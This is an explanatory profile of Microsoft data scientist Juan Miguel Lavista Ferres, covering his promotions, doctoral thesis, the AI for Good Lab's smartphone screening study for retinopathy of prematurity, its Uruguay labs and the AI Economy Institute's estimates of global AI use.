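Lavista Ferres was a senior director of data science in 2017, when the volunteers handed over the SIDS tool, and still held that rank in April 2019. By 9 December 2019, when he wrote on Microsoft's *AI for Good* blog about the second infant-death paper, he was general manager and lab director. Microsoft promoted him to vice president, chief scientist and lab director in April 2021, according to an admiring profile published that year, The Alumni Society's *Juan Miguel Lavista Wants to Be a Force for Good*.

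His last promotion probably came between June 2023 and March 2024, though no announcement of it has surfaced. *Microsoft unveiled its new AI lab in Uruguay*, a report by the government agency Uruguay XXI on an event that most likely took place in June 2023, still calls him "Chief Scientist". In March 2024 the news site Semafor introduced him as corporate vice president and chief data scientist.

The scope of his title is also unclear. Microsoft calls him the company's chief data scientist in its profile of him, but chief data scientist of the AI for Good Lab on its WorkLab podcast page. Almost everything he has published under the title comes from the lab or the AI Economy Institute, so the title probably doesn't mean he runs data science for Windows or Office.

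### A doctorate in mid-career

Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam awarded him a doctorate on 22 May 2023, when he had been directing the lab for more than three years. His thesis, *AI methods and their application to health and prevention using open data*, collects five studies. His supervisors were Huib Mansvelder and Nino Ramirez, who is almost certainly the Jan-Marino Ramirez of the SIDS project.

Three of the chapters are about infant deaths. One is the smoking study. Another, on babies who collapse suddenly soon after birth, led the researchers to stress the need for enough nurses on the ward in that period. The other two chapters are about COVID-19. As in evaluations at the Inter-American Development Bank, the problem was to estimate what would have happened otherwise.

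One of them compares COVID-19 deaths in Washington state with a "synthetic control", a blend of data from several places, weighted to follow Washington's real figures closely before vaccination began. After vaccination, deaths were 27.1% lower than in the blend. Using a blend makes the choice of comparison less arbitrary than picking one similar place, but the estimated effect of the vaccine can still include the effect of something else.

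The last chapter is on infectious conjunctivitis, or pink eye. After public health measures against COVID-19 began, internet searches for it fell by 34% and emergency department visits by 37%. Many people were avoiding hospitals, so the drop in visits alone would be weak evidence that infections fell, but hospital avoidance would not as easily explain the similar drop in searches.

### How the lab chooses its work

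In *Episode 476* of the unSILOed Podcast, Lavista Ferres described how the lab selects projects. It first asks whether AI can solve the problem, and he thinks only a small portion of problems qualify. It then asks whether good data exist and whether it can access them, though the data usually stay with the partner. Finally, because its own staff are experts only in AI, the lab needs a partner who knows the subject, such as specialists in pancreatic cancer for work on that disease.

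The partner must also be able to use the finished model. Lavista Ferres told GeekWire in 2024 that there is "a big difference between solving a problem in theory" and solving it in practice. His example of success was the lab's work with the Carter Center, the peace and health organisation that Jimmy Carter founded. The center's analysts read news in several languages to spot conflicts, and the lab used the center's existing dataset to build models that classify the reports. According to Lavista Ferres, the models classify them as well as the analysts do, and the center now uses them in its daily work.

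### Screening premature babies with a phone

The lab's work on retinopathy of prematurity shows the whole process, because the team published its methods and results in detail. In this disease, blood vessels grow abnormally in a premature baby's retina, and scar tissue can eventually detach it. The disease is the leading cause of preventable childhood blindness. Doctors can usually prevent the blindness if they find the disease early, but it can progress quickly. American guidance calls for a first examination within four weeks of birth, regular checks after that, and treatment within 48 hours of a doctor recognising the need.

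Few places have enough specialists to do this. *AI-Enabled Screening for Retinopathy of Prematurity in Low-Resource Settings* (Ortiz, Patiño and colleagues, 2025) notes that 90% of US counties had no pediatric ophthalmologist in 2022, and that the shortage is worse in Latin America. Earlier AI systems for the disease mostly relied on images from special cameras that poorer hospitals don't have. The team replaced the camera with a smartphone on an adjustable headband and a magnifying lens that the examiner holds over the baby's dilated eye. The equipment costs about $1,000 including the phone, roughly a hundredth of the camera's price.

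The researchers recorded 524 videos of 512 premature babies in Argentina and Mexico between May 2020 and October 2023. Of these babies, 151 had the disease. The team used 56 videos to train the software and 12 to adjust it, and kept the other 456 for testing.

A video of a moving baby contains a lot of useless footage, so the software first has to find the retina. It takes every fifth frame, converts it to grey and looks for the round edge of the lens. The points on a circle with centre (a, b) and radius R satisfy

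x = a + R cos θ, y = b + R sin θ

The program can estimate R roughly from the size of the lens. It then uses a circular Hough transform, in which each edge point in the frame counts as a vote for every centre that could have produced it. The point with the most votes is probably the centre of the lens. The program crops the image to that circle, and a neural network trained on frames that specialists had sorted rejects images without a clear view of the retina.

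A second network estimates the probability that a frame shows the disease. The team trained it on 1,664 frames that three pediatric ophthalmologists had labelled, and penalised it more for missing a sick baby than for raising a false alarm. In its usual form, the penalty for one frame is

−[w · y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p)]

where y is 1 if the frame shows disease and 0 if it doesn't, p is the network's estimated probability of disease, and w is the extra weight on misses. Suppose w is 3, an invented value. Giving a diseased frame a probability of only 10% then costs 6.9, while giving a healthy frame a probability of 90% costs 2.3. The network learns to raise the alarm when in doubt.

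To compare the model with doctors, the team picked 50 test videos at random and took two or three of the best frames from each. Three pediatric ophthalmologists and the model classified the same frames. The team counted a baby as positive if any of its frames was classified as positive, and used the specialists' diagnosis from the whole video as the correct answer.

| Result per baby | Three ophthalmologists' consensus | Model |
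|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of sick babies identified) | 73.3% | 93.3% |
| Specificity (share of healthy babies cleared) | 75.9% | 55.2% |
| Accuracy (share of all judgments correct) | 76.7% | 66.7% |

The model missed fewer sick babies but raised many more false alarms. That may be a good tradeoff for screening. If 30 of every 100 babies have the disease, about the share in the study, the model would flag 28 of those 30, along with 31 healthy babies. A specialist would then examine 59 babies instead of 100, and two sick babies would be missed.

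These figures are less certain than they look. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 15 sick babies, of whom the model found 14 and the doctors 11. The published 95% interval for the model's sensitivity, 86.4% to 100%, matches a calculation using all 50 babies, but sensitivity depends only on the sick ones. With 15, an exact interval runs from about 68% to nearly 100% for the model and from 45% to 92% for the doctors. The model may well be more sensitive, but a difference of three babies is too small to establish that.

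The doctors were also at a disadvantage, because they normally see more than two or three still frames and nobody had trained them to flag uncertain cases. Ortiz and colleagues acknowledged that some frames may not have shown the diseased part of the eye. They also called for a comparison with more specialists and for tests outside Latin America.

The team designed the system for staff with little training, but pediatric ophthalmologists recorded the study's videos. Even with these specialists recording, the software found good images in only 82.5% of the test videos when it checked every fifth frame, and in 87.1% when it checked every second one. The rate might be lower for videos recorded by a nurse, although the software could prompt the nurse to record another while the baby is still there.

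A year earlier, Lavista Ferres, the last of the paper's 13 authors, had told Semafor more simply that the model could diagnose the disease "as well as an ophthalmologist". The published results don't support that as a general claim, since the model was less accurate overall. In 2025 he told GZERO Media that AI is sometimes already the only solution, using the same disease as his example. That argument is stronger, because with about 200,000 ophthalmologists in the world and millions of premature births, many babies will get either a cheap automated screening or none. But only a specialist can give the treatment, so a hospital with the phone and no specialist within reach would identify babies it couldn't help.

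### Other projects, a book and his views

Many of the lab's other projects use AI to search recordings or images for something rare. According to Microsoft, Lavista Ferres announced SPARROW, a tool for measuring biodiversity in remote places, in December 2024, and in 2025 he wrote about finding endangered giraffes in Tanzania and improving breast cancer screening. Project Guacamaya monitors deforestation in the Amazon and identifies animals from images and sounds. In 2025 the lab also worked on telling AI-generated images from real ones.

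The same method can work on seemingly unrelated subjects. After the lab helped marine biologists analyze underwater recordings of beluga whales, another group asked whether the same approach could detect banned weapons in audio from the war in Syria, and it could.

GeekWire told that story in its coverage of *AI for Good: Applications in Sustainability, Humanitarian Action, and Health*, which Wiley scheduled for publication on 9 April 2024. Lavista Ferres wrote the book with researchers from the lab and William Weeks, who is also an author of the retinopathy paper. They describe the lab's projects one by one, including their risks and limits, and hope other scientists will find methods they can reuse.

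In interviews about the book, he told the podcast that a project's success or failure depends mostly on the dataset, and told GeekWire that this is why subject experts are so critical. A data scientist can count the missing values in a hospital file but may not know that one ward records a diagnosis differently from the next. He doesn't expect experts to catch everything. In his view, the only projects with no bugs are the ones nobody uses, so a team should look for its mistakes and fix them quickly.

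He is less interested in predicting how far AI will go. He told Semafor that he tries to avoid discussing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things people can, because people define it through tests. One such test is whether a robot can assemble IKEA furniture, which he said he would fail himself. He expected models to keep improving but did not expect another leap like the one in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. That forecast now looks too cautious, and his own institute has since reported a dramatic rise in software production as AI got better at writing code.

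### Two laboratories in Montevideo

He has also returned to Uruguay in his research. *Uruguay* (April 2023), a Microsoft study of the country's supply of information technology workers, lists him first among seven authors. The industry had sales equal to 3.3% of Uruguay's economic output in 2021 but couldn't fill several kinds of job. The team studied people with relevant skills and compared the country with its neighbours.

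Microsoft has since set up two laboratories at LATU, the Technological Laboratory of Uruguay. The first, the AI Co-Innovation Lab, mainly serves businesses. A company brings a problem, and Microsoft's engineers help it build a prototype for free. Microsoft (2022) announced plans for this lab on 9 June 2022 under another name, the AI & IoT Insider Lab ("IoT" refers to everyday devices that connect to the internet).

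The lab opened on a Wednesday the 21st, according to El Heraldo's *Microsoft inaugura el primer laboratorio de inteligencia artificial de América Latina*. Omar Paganini attended as industry minister, a post he left in late 2023. Between the lab's announcement and his departure, the 21st fell on a Wednesday only in September 2022, December 2022 and June 2023. June 2023 fits best, because at the opening Microsoft's Jun Yamasaki compared AI's sudden arrival to that of the personal computer and the internet, a comparison that became common after ChatGPT.

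Lavista Ferres said at the opening that he hoped the lab would be "a beacon of innovation and learning". It is unclear how much he did to bring it to Montevideo. Chambers's trade magazine article, *Microsoft opens first AI Co-Innovation Lab in Latin America*, credits him with establishing it. But Microsoft didn't mention him in the 2022 announcement, and Yamasaki led the company's Co-Innovation Labs worldwide. He may have argued for Uruguay inside the company, which would fit both accounts.

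The second is a branch of his AI for Good Lab, and reports of it date from March 2026. It is meant to address public problems in areas such as health, the environment and cultural preservation, and several Uruguayan state bodies support it, including the innovation agency ANII and the telephone company Antel. It is South America's first AI for Good Lab. LATU announced it as the continent's first AI laboratory, but that can't be right because the Co-Innovation Lab was already on the same campus. Lavista Ferres helped present the agreement and, as director of the parent lab, is responsible for the branch. Microsoft listed Uruguay among the lab's locations by September 2026, but no opening date is on record.

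In Marcasur's *Uruguay and Microsoft Launch South America's First AI for Good Lab*, the intellectual property firm Pittaluga Abogados welcomed the Uruguay branch but asked how the lab would license its results and how the state would protect the public interest over time. For example, if the lab trains a diagnostic model on records from public hospitals, someone has to decide who may sell the model. LATU's announcement doesn't deal with licensing, and no direct reply from Microsoft is known. Lavista Ferres had addressed a related concern on the podcast, saying that a corporate lab of this kind must stay on the noncommercial, philanthropic side of the company. That is a reasonable principle, but it doesn't determine who owns the lab's results.

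### The AI Economy Institute and the job in late 2026

His newer post, directing the AI Economy Institute, is closer to Microsoft's business. The company calls the institute its flagship think tank. In November 2025, Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* introduced the institute's AI Diffusion Report, which had three indices covering where AI breakthroughs happen, where countries have the infrastructure to expand AI, and where people use it. The third index draws most of the attention, and Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* credits its data to the AI for Good Lab, so his two organisations work closely together.

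In May 2026 the institute estimated that 17.8% of people aged 15 to 64 worldwide had used a generative AI product in the first quarter, up from 16.3% the quarter before, according to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026). The United Arab Emirates led with 70.1%, and the United States was 21st with 31.3%. Campus Technology's *Global AI Use Rises as Adoption Gap Continues to Widen* (2026) quoted Lavista Ferres on the growing gap between richer and poorer countries, with usage at 27.5% in the Global North and 15.4% in the Global South.

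Nobody can count AI users directly, so his team starts from anonymised usage data that Microsoft's own products collect. It then adjusts for the share of people who use other devices and operating systems, for internet access and for population. Suppose, with invented figures, that the adjusted data imply that 30% of a country's internet users use AI, and that 60% of its people are online. The estimate for the whole population is

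0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18, or 18%

The weakest step is probably extrapolating from Microsoft's users to everyone else online. Where most people have only an Android phone, the company observes few of them and has to assume more about the rest. This is more common in poorer countries, so the size of the gap between North and South is known less precisely than it is reported. The institute acknowledges that the measure is imperfect and plans to add others. Lavista Ferres was bolder on Brad Smith's podcast, Tools and Weapons, where he said, "We have a full view of what happens in AI today."

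The institute also supports outside researchers through fellowships. Its first two groups of fellows studied education and the start of careers. According to Microsoft's *New cohort of AI Economy Institute Fellows to examine frontier AI firms* (2026), it named a third group in July 2026 to study "frontier firms", organisations that adopt AI early and reorganise work around it. The new group has 23 fellows, a few of them from the previous group. The institute has received more than 800 responses to its calls for proposals. The University of Essex's *Essex economists appointed Fellows at Microsoft AI Economy Institute* (2026) confirms two of the appointments, Friederike Mengel and Christoph Siemroth.

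Microsoft gains when more people adopt the AI it sells, so the institute has a conflict of interest. Outside fellows reduce the problem if they can publish unwelcome results. In its announcement, Microsoft promises empirical evidence but doesn't say on what terms fellows can publish.

Lavista Ferres also still directs the lab, according to a 2026 speaker biography from the Milken Institute, an American think tank. Microsoft lists branches in Abu Dhabi, Nairobi, New York, Redmond, Strasbourg and Uruguay, and counts more than 350 projects since 2018. That would be over 40 a year, but the company doesn't define a project, so a short analysis after a storm may count the same as three years of filming babies' eyes.

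On 21 September 2026, Microsoft's *AI for Good* blog listed him as chief data scientist above his latest post on the spread of AI. No report of a change has surfaced since.
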